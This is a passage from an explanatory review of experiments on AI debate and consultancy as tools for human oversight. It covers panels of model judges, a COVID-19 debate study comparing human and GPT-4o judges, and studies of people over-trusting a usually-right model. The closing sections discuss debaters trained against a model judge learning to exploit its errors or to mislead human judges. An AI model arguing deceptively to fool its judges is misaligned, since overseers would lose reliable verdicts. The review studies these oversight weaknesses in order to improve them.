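Voting hardly helped the models. It raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8% for three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, and from 52.5% to 56.3% for seven copies, but neither gain was significant. Copies of one model are likely to share errors, and these panels also had a built-in majority for one belief. The models' confidence was misleading because they were more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, even when that belief was false.

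The copies tended to conform when they discussed their answers. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that had started with the right answer abandoned it. Discussion helped seven-member panels drawn from five different models, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic profiles in their instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the profiles from that of the models. It also didn't test voting in mixed panels, which would be the closest comparison with the human groups.

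### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

Assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for convictions people have held for years. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Both groups judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim or one copy defended an assigned answer, and the judge could ask questions.

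| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount, but they differed in how they responded to consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges kept that answer in 39.5% of sessions and sceptics in 60.9%. A statistical test of whether the two groups respond differently to the two formats was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

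General views on COVID-19 hardly predicted accuracy on these claims, since the two groups started about two percentage points apart. In the technology experiment, people with a true general belief started at 61.7% accuracy and people with a false one at 20.0%. So the COVID-19 claims were a less demanding test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief, even though the topic was more divisive.

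The comparison between formats is also flawed because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were barely more accurate before reading anything, so they probably didn't know more about COVID-19, but they may have read the arguments more carefully.

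Model judges received the same claims. After debates, GPT-4o without any special instructions was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the human score of 70.1%. That looks like a good substitute until one compares the individual verdicts. GPT-4o and the human judge agreed on only 67.9% of them. If these three figures describe the same sessions, they imply roughly this split:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
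|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54% | 16% |
| Person wrong | 16% | 14% |

People were wrong in 30% of sessions, and the model was also wrong in fewer than half of those. The model was wrong in another 16% of sessions, where the person was right.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew these details and 77.3% when they didn't. The researchers present this as promising for oversight, and it may be, but the details didn't bring GPT-4o's judgments closer to those of the human judges after debates, where agreement went from 67.9% to 66.1%. After consultancies, agreement rose from 52.2% to 64.7%.

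### When the assistant is usually right

In most of these experiments, an AI system argued for a wrong answer half the time. A person supervising a capable system would expect it to be right far more often, which is itself a prior belief. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a language model whose initial answers were right on three of the four. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answer every time.

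Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which resembles a one-round debate. On average, they raised the odds of the model's answer by a factor of about 3, compared with 5 in the other group. They were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, but their lower trust didn't help when it was right, and there was no significant benefit overall. Their stated probabilities were slightly less accurate, because deferring to the model works well when it is right three times out of four.

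The second study gave 106 freelancers more time. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions, seeing GPT-4's answer to each one and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, again no better than accepting GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than everyone in the main study.

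Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same thing happened in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any part of the explanation raised people's trust in its conclusion, although a wrong explanation can contain many true statements.

The study didn't test a full debate, so it leaves open whether several rounds would do better. It shows that a judge's expectations need to be part of the experiment. Assigning sides at random removes the judge's reason to defer, and so removes a bias that a real supervisor would probably have. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

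### What a model judge can stand in for

Model judges are most useful for comparing formats cheaply. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with both kinds of judge, and the COVID-19 experiment found the same with people and with every version of the model judge. Models can also expose a faulty rule before anyone pays for human judges. Even a ranking of formats needs some checking, because Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with debate than with consultancy on the technology questions.

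Results with model judges are much less reliable for predicting how accurate people will be or which arguments will fool them. This matters most in training, where debaters learn to exploit the errors of a frozen judge. In the table of COVID-19 verdicts, the model was wrong and the person right in 16% of sessions. In cases like these, a debater could learn tricks that would fail on a person. In another 16%, the person was wrong and the model right. Training against the model would discourage the kinds of arguments that mislead people in such cases, but it wouldn't reveal that people fall for them and still need protection from them.

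To find out how well results with model judges hold for human judges, experimenters would need to compare the verdicts of both on the same transcripts, in both orders of presentation, and report how often people and models make the same mistakes. They would also need to know how often two people agree. If a model and a person agree on 68% of debates, that is poor when two people agree on 90%, but about as good as can be expected when two people agree on 70%.

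The more demanding test would extend the design of Perez and colleagues to trained debaters. Experimenters would train the debaters against a model judge, save debates from several stages of training and show them to people. If the model's accuracy fell during training while people's held steady, the debaters would have found weaknesses in the model that people don't share. If both fell, the debaters would have learned to mislead people as well. Experimenters should tell some of the human judges which answer the model prefers and that it is usually right. They should then compare those judges' accuracy with the accuracy of always accepting the model's answer.

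Such a test would need far more human verdicts than most studies have collected. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a change in accuracy from 75% to 80%, a study needs about 1,100 independent verdicts at each stage. The five human experiments by Carro and colleagues collected fewer than half that many in total.
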